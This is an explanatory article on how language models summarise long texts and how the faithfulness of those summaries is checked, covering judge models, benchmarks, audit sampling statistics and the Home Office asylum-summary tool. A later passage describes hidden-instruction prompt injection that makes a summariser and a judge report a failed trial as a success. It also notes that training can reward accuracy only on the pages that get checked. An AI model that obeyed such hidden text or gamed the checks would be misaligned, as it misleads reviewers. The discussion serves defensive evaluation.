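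Unlike these methods, which all cut the source by a fixed rule, a recursive language model decides how to cut it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the source in a programming environment outside the model's context window. At first, the model receives only basic facts about the source, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the source, cut it up, send the pieces to other models and combine their answers.

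The gains were large on tasks where almost every part of the source matters. One test requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text in the ordinary way and 58 as a recursive model. The score rose to 76 when the models it called could divide their own pieces further. Another test consists of questions about 1,000 documents that total 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5's context window can hold. The recursive version answered 91% correctly. A system that summarised the documents as it went along answered about 70% correctly, but it used a much weaker model to write the summaries.

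None of these tests required a summary, so the results show only that the method can handle long sources. It also performed worse when the first decision about how to divide the source was poor. Deeper recursion often hurt the performance of a second model, Qwen3-Coder, because that model made so many coding mistakes.

With the fixed tree, a reviewer can be sure that every passage goes through the model. A recursive model may search for likely keywords and open only the passages that match, so it can miss something unexpected in an unlikely chapter. But its code and calls leave a record, which software could compare with the source to list the passages that no model received.

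Such a list would show which passages the model opened, but not whether it understood them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the model as solving each subproblem in a separate context and passing only the answer back up, so the mistaken marriage proposal would get through as easily as it got through the tree.

### When a model can take in the whole book

Models in 2021 had such small context windows that they had to summarize long texts in pieces. Most novels now fit into a single request, though a year of transcripts may not. It is unclear whether a single pass gives a better summary. When Ou and Lapata checked summaries of one novel by hand, 60.0% of the claims from a single pass were correct, almost the same as with ordinary merging.

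Xu and colleagues give a reason why working in pieces can still beat a single pass. If a model's losses grow faster than the length of the text, while the loss on each fixed-size piece stays limited, then working in pieces must do better beyond some length. In their tests, weaker models that worked in pieces beat GPT-4o in a single pass on some long inputs. GPT-4o is an old model, but the advantage also appears with GPT-5. On a test of 131,000 tokens, well within GPT-5's context window, Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 44 for a single pass and 56 for the recursive version.

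In 2024, readers found that Claude 3 Opus's single-pass summaries gave too much weight to endings, and newer models still have this problem. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton et al., 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models emphasised the ends of the books more than Wikipedia's writers did. Working in pieces doesn't guarantee a better balance. The labellers complained that the 2021 summaries concentrated on earlier material.

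A clearer drawback of summarising a book in a single pass is that the summary is harder to trace to its source. There are no intermediate summaries, so someone has to work out afterwards which part of the book each sentence came from. Hicke and colleagues needed this information for their comparison and found it hard to get. They had models match summary sentences with chapters, and supplied one chapter at a time because they expected that giving a model the whole novel would cause the errors they were studying. They then compared the models' matches with human ones for four novels, using a score that penalises both wrong and missed matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 88 out of 100, GPT-5.2 scored 83, and matching by shared words scored 22. A reviewer who relies on such software will usually, but not always, reach the right chapter.

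A reviewer checking a claim about one event may not need a tree. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tested a search method that uses the structure of books. On questions about novels, the method did about as well overall as a plain search through all the passages. The structure helped when the answer had to be gathered from many passages, but not when it was a single local fact.

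A link to one chapter is also least useful for claims that depend on many places in the text. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test set of summaries of up to 100,000 tokens of fiction, finding the errors requires comparing distant chapters. A reviewer who has a tree or a chapter reference still has to make those comparisons.

A reviewer can also ask a model that has the whole book for chapter summaries or citations. These help the reviewer find passages, but they don't replace the tree. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, the model wrote the final summary from the summaries below it, so a mistake came either from those summaries or from the last step. Chapter summaries written separately have their own mistakes, and they can be right where the final summary is wrong. The reviewer also has to check the citations, since Ou and Lapata found that models had difficulty producing accurate ones.

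## Can software measure faithfulness over such lengths?

Checking citations and following claims down a tree both take reviewers time, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison with the source. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. *DocScope* (2026) tested recent judge models that cost between a tenth of a cent and about three cents per question. They agreed with human labels on individual facts about 91% of the time. Summaries of novels are harder to judge. In a test from August 2026, the best judge was right about five times out of six, and a popular cheaper metric did no better than guessing.

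### Three ways to compare a summary with its source

Entailment models estimate how likely a statement is to follow from a passage. Suppose that in the passage a captain kills his mate with an oar. "The captain killed the mate" follows from this, "the mate killed the captain" contradicts it, and "the captain regretted the killing" does neither. A good entailment model can distinguish the first two statements, which is impossible by counting shared words.

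SummaC pairs the sentences of the summary with those of the source, scores each pair for entailment, and combines the scores. AlignScore uses a model trained on entailment, question answering and summarisation together. MiniCheck is a small classifier that checks one sentence at a time and is nearly as accurate as GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a model of this kind to score 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials, and defined a summary's faithfulness as the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

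QAGS and QuestEval use questions instead. Software turns the summary into questions, such as "Who killed the mate?", answers each one from the summary and from the source, and compares the answers. A mismatch suggests an error, though it may also mean the software failed to find the answer in the source.

The third approach splits the summary into claims and asks a judge model whether each is supported. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 for the splitting and told it to make every claim understandable by itself, since nobody can check "he confronts her" without knowing who they are. They compared 100 of the claims with the summaries and found nothing added or distorted. The score is the fraction of claims judged supported.

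None of the three can detect omissions. They also need the right part of the source, and many of the older metrics can process only short texts.

### Finding the evidence first

Cutting off the end of a long source to fit a detector's window works very badly. A detector that stops at page 20 of a contract cannot check a claim about the termination clause on page 40. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, tested small detectors on AI-written answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, after planting false statements in half of the answers. A detector with a window of 8,000 tokens caught 6% of the hallucinations, and one with a window of 32,000 caught 55%.

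A better method searches the source for relevant passages. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a version that works with any metric. For each sentence of the summary, software finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds a few neighbouring sentences to each, which gives K short passages. Then:

score of a sentence = the highest score the metric gives it against any one of the K passages

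score of the summary = the average of its sentence scores

This works well if a single passage contains all the evidence. But suppose a summary contains the true sentence "Nora sells her mother's house to pay her brother's debt". The debt comes up in chapter 2. Nora sells the house in chapter 14 without giving a reason, and in chapter 20 the lender mentions that a woman has paid him. None of these passages supports the whole sentence, so the metric might score them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The sentence then gets 0.4, and a program with a cutoff of 0.5 rejects it. Retrieving more passages doesn't help, because the formula never combines two of them.

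A more lenient metric has the opposite problem. If it gives chapter 14 a score of 0.6 because Nora does sell the house there, it will probably also accept the false sentence "Nora sells her mother's house to pay for her wedding". Because only the highest score counts, one passage that seems to support a sentence outweighs any number of passages that contradict it. For example, a murderer's alibi in chapter 5 can count as support for the claim that he is innocent, even if he confesses in chapter 30.

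### Scores that change when the meaning does not

Rewording a summary without changing its meaning shouldn't affect its faithfulness score. Mujahid and colleagues tested this on six metrics, including SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The sources were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways:

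- paraphrasing them
- simplifying the sentences
- replacing words with synonyms
- using a smaller vocabulary
- turning statements into equivalent negatives, as in "she did not leave" for "she stayed"
- condensing them further
- adding an unrelated sentence copied from the source

Every metric's scores changed in response to some of these edits. AlignScore and one of the two versions of SummaC were especially unreliable. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, but it was less steady on the equivalent negatives, particularly in the legal summaries.

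The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. For expert-written summaries of the science fiction stories, MiniCheck averaged 0.19 and another metric, UniEval, averaged 0.70, although both used the same retrieval settings. AlignScore averaged 0.36 for the legal summaries when it compared each summary sentence with single sentences from the source. The average rose to 0.64 when the software added the two neighbouring sentences on each side of the source sentence. The result of a rule such as "accept anything above 0.5" would therefore depend on the metric and its settings as much as on the summary.

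In the stories and the judgments, sentences that resembled many parts of the source tended to get lower scores than specific ones. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this to scattered evidence, which seems plausible, though broad statements may also be less faithful. The study had no human ratings that could settle this or show how often the metrics are wrong, but it does show that they are unstable. Some of GPT-4o's edits may also have changed the meaning.

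Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, did have human ratings, from eight datasets whose sources averaged fewer than 8,000 words. They measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of faithful items that the judge passes + share of unfaithful items that it flags) ÷ 2

Guessing scores 50%, and so does passing everything, no matter how rare errors are. GPT-4o averaged 64.1% when given the whole source. MiniCheck reached 63.3% when it checked each document separately and kept the highest score. Averaging the scores across documents gave 58.1%, and taking the highest was the best of the rules tested, despite its faults. GPT-4o's results ranged from 52% on one set of news summaries to 80% on summaries of medical papers.

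The order of the documents also affected GPT-4o's verdicts. Wan and colleagues moved the most relevant documents to the beginning, middle or end of the input and left everything else the same. On the news summaries, where the original order was random, balanced accuracy changed by up to 7.8 percentage points. That dataset has only 90 summaries, so a few changed verdicts could account for much of that change. On average, the change was largest when the most relevant documents were in the middle.

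Wan and colleagues recommend checking each document separately, because their order then can't matter. That makes sense for news stories, each complete in itself, but for a novel it brings back the problem with Nora's house.

### Giving the judge the whole book

Once context windows were large enough, researchers could skip the search and give a judge model the entire novel. Kim and colleagues tried this in 2024 on 723 claims about seven of the books in their study. Readers had rated 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful. The researchers left out partly supported claims, which would have been harder to classify.

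They reported F1, a score that combines two quantities. For unfaithful claims, these are:

precision = unfaithful claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged

recall = unfaithful claims flagged ÷ all unfaithful claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. A judge that flags every claim has perfect recall but poor precision.

| Judge and evidence | F1 on unfaithful claims, out of 100 |
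|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quotations chosen by readers | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 58.2 |

Even the quotations readers had chosen to justify their ratings helped little, perhaps because they were short and hard to understand out of context. The whole book helped much more, but Kim and colleagues still considered the best result too poor to rely on. Many of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes involved confusion between characters, claims that required common sense, or claims about something other than the plot.

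Claude 3 Opus had an F1 of 95.5 on the faithful claims, only 0.5 points higher than a judge that called every claim faithful would have scored, because only 69 of the 723 claims were unfaithful.

Irrelevant text can make a model less accurate at checking facts. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models usually checked facts less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, even though the evidence was included each time. However, if the context leaves out necessary evidence, a correct verdict can be impossible.

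Some of the same researchers then built a harder test called NoCha, described in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels. The claims in a pair are almost identical, but one is true and the other false. The claims in one pair differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. She can't, because the supposed key is really the cure for a poisoning. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

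GPT-4o had the best score in 2024, 55.8%, and no open-weight model beat chance. The models' explanations were often wrong even when their labels were right, so a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee that the model understood the book. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4% by early 2025, which they describe as still far below human performance. If a model were equally likely to get each claim right, independently of the other, getting both claims right in 67.4% of pairs would mean getting about 82% of single claims right.

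*ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for small models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 64.9% of the paper's NoCha questions correctly, and GPT-5 nano answered 60.4%. These figures count single answers, for which guessing gives 50%, so they aren't comparable with the pair scores. They are also weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

Training makes a model better at checking claims about books, but the gain is smaller on claims written by people who have read them. Pham and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on thousands of true and false claims that Claude had written from chapter outlines. On new claims of the same kind, the share of pairs of true and false claims it judged correctly rose from 27.9% to 76.0%. On NoCha, the share rose from 16.5% to 32.2%. Human readers wrote the NoCha claims, which often depend on details that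 an outline leaves out.

### A test at 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* tests judges on whole summaries instead of single claims. Its 600 test summaries cover 16,000 to 100,000 tokens of Chinese and English fiction, and half of them contain errors. The table gives balanced accuracy by source length.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
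| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| MiniCheck | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

MiniCheck passed almost everything at 16,000 tokens, including 98% of the summaries with errors. Its context window is 32,000 tokens, so the longer sources don't fit. Results can fall below 50% because the researchers counted answers without a valid score as wrong.

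Length hurt some judges much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse with longer sources, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not. But the test included only 100 summaries of the longest sources, so the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score of 83% is 75% to 90%. The test also didn't include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Fable 5, which other researchers used to check facts in 2026, so the best available judges may do better.

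Some of the correct answers in the test came from judge models too. For part of the test set, three models wrote the summaries, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 assessed them, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision. For another part, models planted errors in human-written summaries. Two people checked 204 of the 600 summaries. For the rest, a judge's score partly measures how well the judge agrees with other judge models.

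The judges were much better at finding some kinds of error than others. GPT-5.2-chat found 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events, and all the models had difficulty detecting wrong causes. This is worrying because reversed causes and events in the wrong order are among the mistakes that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues still found in summaries by leading models. The judges also rejected faithful summaries for changing the wording or omitting a minor detail. Sometimes a judge reported an error and then offered a correction identical to the original sentence.

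Checking a summary in short segments didn't reliably help. The researchers matched each segment with the relevant parts of the source and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy from 81% to 83% but lowered the older DeepSeek-V3's from 68% to 51%. Checking more segments gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of faithful claims, and its errors are independent, it has a 71% chance of rejecting at least one claim in a summary with 24 faithful claims.

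### What a flag is worth

Half of the summaries in LongNovel contain errors. If errors are rarer in practice, a larger share of a judge's flags will be false alarms.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and a judge gives the right verdict 83% of the time on both good and bad summaries.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Correct summaries | 153 | 747 | 900 |
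| Total | 236 | 764 | 1,000 |

Of the 236 summaries the judge flagged, only 83, or 35%, are wrong. The other 153 are correct, and reading their source novels at six hours each would take over 900 hours. The share of flagged summaries that are wrong would rise to 83% if half of all summaries were wrong, and fall below 5% if 1% were.

The judge is still useful because only 17 of the 764 summaries it passes are wrong, or about 2%, compared with 10% of the whole set. Someone who can tolerate a 2% error rate could use the passed summaries and discard or redo the others. But the share of summaries it flags needs to be corrected with human labels before anyone uses it as the error rate, since here the judge flags 23.6% of summaries when only 10% are wrong.

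The base rate also makes it hard to compare studies. This judge has a balanced accuracy of 83%, but its F1 on the wrong summaries is about 49. With equal numbers of right and wrong summaries, its F1 would be 83. Claude 3 Opus scored its 58.2 on a set of claims of which about 10% were unfaithful. So the 2024 result isn't necessarily worse than the best one in LongNovel, and we can't tell from the two tests how much judges have improved.

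### Mistakes that the summariser and the judge share

The 17 wrong summaries that pass are a bigger problem if the judge tends to miss the same things as the model that wrote them. Both may misread an ironic remark or confuse two characters with similar names. The judge then passes the summary, and a reader who sees that it passed becomes more confident in the mistake.

The judge test by Kim and colleagues provides some evidence of this. Given the whole book, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 44.0 on the unfaithful claims in Mixtral's summaries and 35.7 on those in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but only 10.9 on those in its own. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.0 on the unfaithful claims in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, so it was possible to find them. But with just 69 unfaithful claims spread across five summarisers, each of these figures depends on a few verdicts. Both judges scored zero on the summaries by Claude 3 Opus,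 which contained very few unfaithful claims.

Models that write summaries and models that judge them may also share a weakness with the middle of a long source. Wan and colleagues found that models often summarised the beginning and end of their input more faithfully than the middle. GPT-4o's verdicts as a judge were also most sensitive to order when the important documents were in the middle. Such a judge may be least dependable where summaries contain the most errors. The finding about summaries is uncertain, however, because it relies mainly on MiniCheck, which agreed only modestly with human ratings in the same study.

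If several judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should beat any one of them. Three independent judges that are each right 83% of the time would have a correct majority about 92% of the time. In LongNovel, a vote among DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 83% at 64,000 tokens and 82% at 100,000, which was not significantly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone.

The test doesn't show whether the three judges make the same mistakes. Two were weaker than the third, and even if all three were fully independent, a vote based on their actual scores would have reached only about 87% at 64,000 tokens and 84% at 100,000. One hundred summaries at each length are too few to distinguish those figures from the observed ones.

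*SciTrue* (2026), which checked scientific claims against tables and figures, also found little benefit from adding a judge. Adding Claude Fable 5 to a group that already included GPT-5.5 raised the share of correctly labelled pairs from 95.6% to 96.2%. The paper suggests that the judges are becoming stronger and more alike. Starting at 95.6% also left little room for improvement.

Different judges may be more useful for removing false alarms. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), two judges checked short texts that models had written from structured data. The judges tended to agree on real errors, but each raised its own false alarms. Their rankings of the models were comparable, but their absolute scores were not, because one judge was more lenient on faithfulness and stricter on fluency.

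Suppose a second judge, also right 83% of the time, checks the 1,000 summaries, and a reviewer looks only at those that both flag. If the judges' mistakes are independent, they will both flag about 95 summaries, of which 69 are wrong. The reviewer wastes far less time but misses 31 wrong summaries instead of 17. If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, they will both flag the original 236, so adding the second judge will not help.

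A related problem is self-preference, where a judge gives higher ratings to its own writing or to text that resembles it. Pham and colleagues cite three earlier papers on this bias, and had GPT-4o validate the claims that Claude wrote. But a model that rates its own writing highest isn't necessarily benefiting from self-preference. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026), GPT-4o rated its own podcast scripts the most faithful, averaging 3.89 against 3.75 for the next model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers repeated the comparison with a Qwen model as the judge, and the results agreed.

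A judge from another company doesn't protect against misleading text in the source, because both models read it. Someone who expects an AI system to summarise a document could hide an instruction in it to describe a failed trial as a success. The instruction could, for instance, be in white letters on a white page, where a person reading a printed copy wouldn't see it. If both the summariser and the judge follow it, a false summary passes.

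In the study by Kim and colleagues, author biographies and dedications misled most of the summarisers. Claude 3 Opus was the exception, but it still failed to produce a final summary for two of the 26 books because the extra pages made the story incoherent. Nobody had written these pages to deceive a model, and they contained no instructions, so these results don't show how often a deliberate attempt would work or whether it would also fool the judge.

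A judge that receives only a few retrieved passages is less likely to encounter a hidden instruction than one that receives the whole document. But a hidden sentence could instead state that the trial succeeded. A search for evidence would probably retrieve that sentence as the closest match, and taking the highest score would let it outweigh every table of results that contradicts it.

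## How many spot checks are enough?

People have to check a random sample of summaries against their sources to estimate the error rate, whether or not they also use a judge model's flags. The number of checks they need depends mostly on how rare the errors are, but first they have to decide what to put in the sample.

### Summaries, claims or passages

An auditor who samples whole summaries can estimate what share of them fail some standard, such as containing no serious error. Anyone who relies on one summary at a time needs this number. An auditor who samples single claims can estimate what share of them the source doesn't support. That number is good for comparing two systems, but it doesn't measure omissions. To estimate those, the auditor has to sample passages from the source and check whether the summary left out anything it should have covered.

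If 2% of claims are false, errors are independent, and each summary has 24 claims, about 38% of summaries contain at least one false claim. If the errors are all in a few summaries where half the claims are false, only 4% of summaries are affected. An auditor who draws single claims from a large pool can't tell these situations apart.

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In the first, three annotators each rated the whole summary. In the second, three annotators judged every clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers. When the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases out of the papers, the standard deviation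 fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3.

This is partly because an average of many small judgements varies less than a single large one. For the stories, the ratings of whole summaries also came from an earlier study with different annotators. But both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, and judging individual clauses showed where the errors were.

Judging every clause takes a long time, so the researchers looked at what would have happened if each annotator had judged only a random half. Scores from half the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (a measure of how well two rankings agree, where 1 means they are identical). But the spread between annotators' scores rose by 30% to 40%. For summaries of the papers, annotators who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer would have agreed less than if they had rated each summary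 as a whole.

Checking a random half of a summary's claims worked on summaries from 2023 or earlier, which were full of errors. Krishna and colleagues warn that it may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. If one of 24 claims is false, a reviewer who checks 12 at random has a 50% chance of missing it. If two are false, the chance of missing both is 24%.

Checking half of the claims also doesn't halve the work, because most of the effort is in getting to know the source. In a separate test with planted errors, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, and 41 seconds over all clauses. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source cut the median for the first five to 85 seconds, but it didn't reduce the overall time or improve accuracy, which was 92% with the highlights and 93% without. The software that chose the highlights put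 the best sentence among its top three only 61% of the time, but accuracy was also 92% with highlights that the researchers picked by hand. Most of the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source anyway.

It is therefore tempting to check many claims from each of a few summaries. The trouble is that claims from one summary tend to be good or bad together, so each extra claim adds less information. Statisticians express this as a design effect:

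design effect = 1 + (claims per summary − 1) × correlation between claims in the same summary

Suppose an auditor checks 15 claims in each of 20 summaries, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 2.4, so the 300 checks give about as much information as checking 125 claims from 125 different summaries.

### The chance of meeting an error

If a share p of all items are wrong, each random check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a good one. For n checks:

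chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 checks and a 5% error rate, the chance of finding at least one error is 64%, so more than a third of such audits would find none. The table lists the number of checks needed to raise that chance to 95%, and how long they would take one person if each source were a novel that took a full working day to check.

| True error rate | Checks needed | Time for novels |
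|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 3 months |
| 1% | 299 | about 16 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 13 years |

These numbers hold only if the checker recognises every error, and people miss some. At a 1% error rate, a checker who notices 70% of errors needs 427 checks instead of 299.

If n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A hundred checks without an error rule out rates above about 3%, while twenty rule out only those above about 15%. A manager who finds no errors in twenty summaries may therefore still be using a tool that gets one in ten wrong.

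If an auditor finds one error in 100 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.7%, up from about 3% with no errors. This is a smaller rise than people tend to expect. A 4.7% limit may still be acceptable for notes of a routine meeting, but even 3% would be far too high for allergy entries in medical records.

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the collection, as long as the sample is a small part of it. Three hundred random checks measure the error rate in a million summaries almost as precisely as in ten thousand, which makes sampling attractive for large collections. "We checked 1% of everything" is therefore not a useful description of an audit, because 1% could be ten checks from a thousand summaries or 10,000 from a million.

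When the sample does contain errors, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)

An auditor who finds 8 errors in 100 checks can estimate the error rate at 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.3 points, or about 3% to 13%. They need four times as many checks to halve the width of that interval.

This formula goes wrong when errors are few. With no errors, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which would mean that 20 clean checks had proved the error rate was zero. In a 2025 position paper, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argued against using this kind of interval for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because it is usually much too narrow. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, is a simple replacement.

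### Checking some items more than others

A purely random sample may contain very little of what matters most. Suppose a tool has summarised 10,000 interviews, 1,000 of which took place through an interpreter. A random sample of 200 will include about 20 of those, too few to say much about them.

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the collection into groups and samples each one separately. Say they check 100 summaries from each group and find 5 errors among the ordinary interviews and 20 among the interpreted ones. Simply pooling the results would give 25 errors in 200, or 12.5%. But the interpreted interviews are only a tenth of the collection, so the right calculation is:

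0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

The overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from 200 purely random checks, at plus or minus 3.9 points instead of 3.4. In return, the auditor learns that the tool does four times worse on interpreted interviews, which would not be visible from a single figure of 6.5%.

Risk-weighted sampling takes this further by setting each item's chance of selection by how likely it is to be wrong or how much harm a mistake would do. Each error found is then weighted by the inverse of that chance. In the earlier example, a judge model flagged 236 of 1,000 summaries and passed 764. An auditor might check half of the flagged summaries and 5% of the others, about 156 in total. Each error found would then count as two if the summary had been flagged and as twenty if it had been passed.

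This is an efficient way to find bad summaries, but a single error found in the passed group can change the estimated error rate substantially. Suppose the auditor finds 42 errors in the flagged group. The estimate is then 8.4% if they find no errors in the passed group, 10.4% if they find one, and 12.4% if they find two. Checking more of the passed summaries would make the estimate more stable. It would be worse to check none of them, because the auditor would have no way to learn what the judge had missed.

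### Why the draw has to be random and secret

All of these formulas assume that the items to check are chosen at random. A reviewer who picks summaries that look odd may well find more errors, but the error rate in those summaries doesn't apply to the rest. A reviewer who reads whatever is shortest, or always starts with the opening chapter, will underestimate the error rate if the errors are mostly elsewhere. The reviewer also has to keep to the original sample, because replacing a transcript that is missing or three times as long as the others with an easier one biases the result.

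Nobody who produces the summaries should be able to predict the sample. If a contractor knows that the client checks every hundredth summary, the contractor can take special care over those. Training can cause a similar problem without anyone planning it. If people always check the first ten pages, and their verdicts become the training signal, the model gets rewarded for accuracy on those pages. To prevent this, the auditor can select the sample with random numbers once the summaries are final.

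Repeating an audit until it comes out well also defeats its purpose. At a 5% error rate, 59 checks will find no errors just under 5% of the time. If a department can try ten times with fresh samples and report only the best result, its chance of a clean audit rises to about 39%. Fixing the errors found in each failed attempt barely changes this, because they affect only a handful of the thousands of summaries. The department should write down its audit plan, including when to stop, before the first check.

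### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interviews with claimants. The transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Decision-makers who had the summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review normally took about 72 minutes.

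Technical specialists reviewed every summary in the pilot before anyone used it, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but that result applies to summaries that specialists had already screened.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which represents six of the 26 people who answered a survey. If those 26 were a random sample of users, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 42%. The sample may not have been random, because 57% of the people asked didn't reply. The researchers left out a second survey because only six people answered it. The evaluation recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and then monitoring accuracy continuously.

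In April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, still gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% when a member of Parliament asked about error rates (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). In a second written answer with the same title, dated 28 April, he said the tool had become operational the day before.

The first figures from live use came from a freedom-of-information request. The Home Office's response, quoted in Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), said that its specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. On 12 October, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published an investigation of the tool. Its web summary, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, says that the error rate was higher than in the pilot and that specialists had checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced from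 April to July. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives more figures from the full 20-page report.

If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 17% to 28%. Open Rights Group says the Home Office refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality assurance, so outsiders can't tell whether the specialists chose the summaries at random. The 22% figure overstates the tool's overall failure rate if they concentrated on difficult interviews, and may understate it if they chose short ones to save time.

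Nineteen summaries are also unaccounted for, because 139 and 45 add up to only 184. Excluding them raises the failure rate to 24%, and counting them all as failures raises it to 32%.

According to Illingworth, summaries that fail or that a checker flags go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that reached it failed again. Electronic Immigration Network quotes Open Rights Group's conclusion that 22% of the sample was unfit for use according to the first review and 15% according to the second. If the second review is more reliable, 15% is the better estimate, with an interval of about 11% to 20%.

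It is less clear than the headline suggests that the tool got worse after the pilot. The pilot's test group logged 334 cases. If specialists reviewed about that many summaries, the 9% has an interval of roughly 6% to 12%. The 22% is well above that range, but the 15% is only just distinguishable from the 9%. The specialists in the pilot also applied a different standard, removing summaries with missing information, whereas the later rule is more lenient about omissions.

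Under the rule Illingworth quotes from the Home Office's September 2026 response, a summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. The marking form's five criteria include relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score can't by itself fail a summary.

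Suppose a claimant describes two arrests and a beating in custody, and the summary includes only the arrests. The summary could pass, because everything in it is consistent with the transcript and the decision-maker can still see what kind of case this is. A specialist might instead fail it as useless for orientation without the beating, so the rule can catch some omissions. But nobody can work out from the published failure rate how often the tool leaves out something that matters to the claim.

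The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The 0.3% figure is based instead on an estimate of 70,000 cases, or four months at the department's average of 17,515 a month. Some of those cases may not have involved a newly summarised interview. The tool had also been in use for only a little over three months by the end of July. At the same monthly rate, that would be about 55,000 cases, and the share checked would be nearly 0.4%.

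Checking only a small share of the summaries has little effect on the error-rate estimate. A random sample of 203 gives practically the same interval whether the tool wrote 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The small share matters because specialists no longer screen the summaries before use. In the pilot, a bad summary had to get past a specialist to reach a decision-maker. If the tool has since written 10,000 summaries and 22% would fail, about 2,200 are bad, and the specialists have seen 45 of them.

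More checks would be feasible. At 72 minutes each, reading the transcripts for 203 checks takes about 244 hours, or six to seven weeks of one person's time. A larger sample could also show whether failures are more common for particular nationalities or for interviews through an interpreter. Most nationalities would have only a handful of the 203 checks.

The government's main answer is that the summary doesn't determine the outcome of a claim. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before deciding, and that the department's quality assurance includes checking whether they have considered all the documents submitted. If they do read everything, they may notice errors in the summary.

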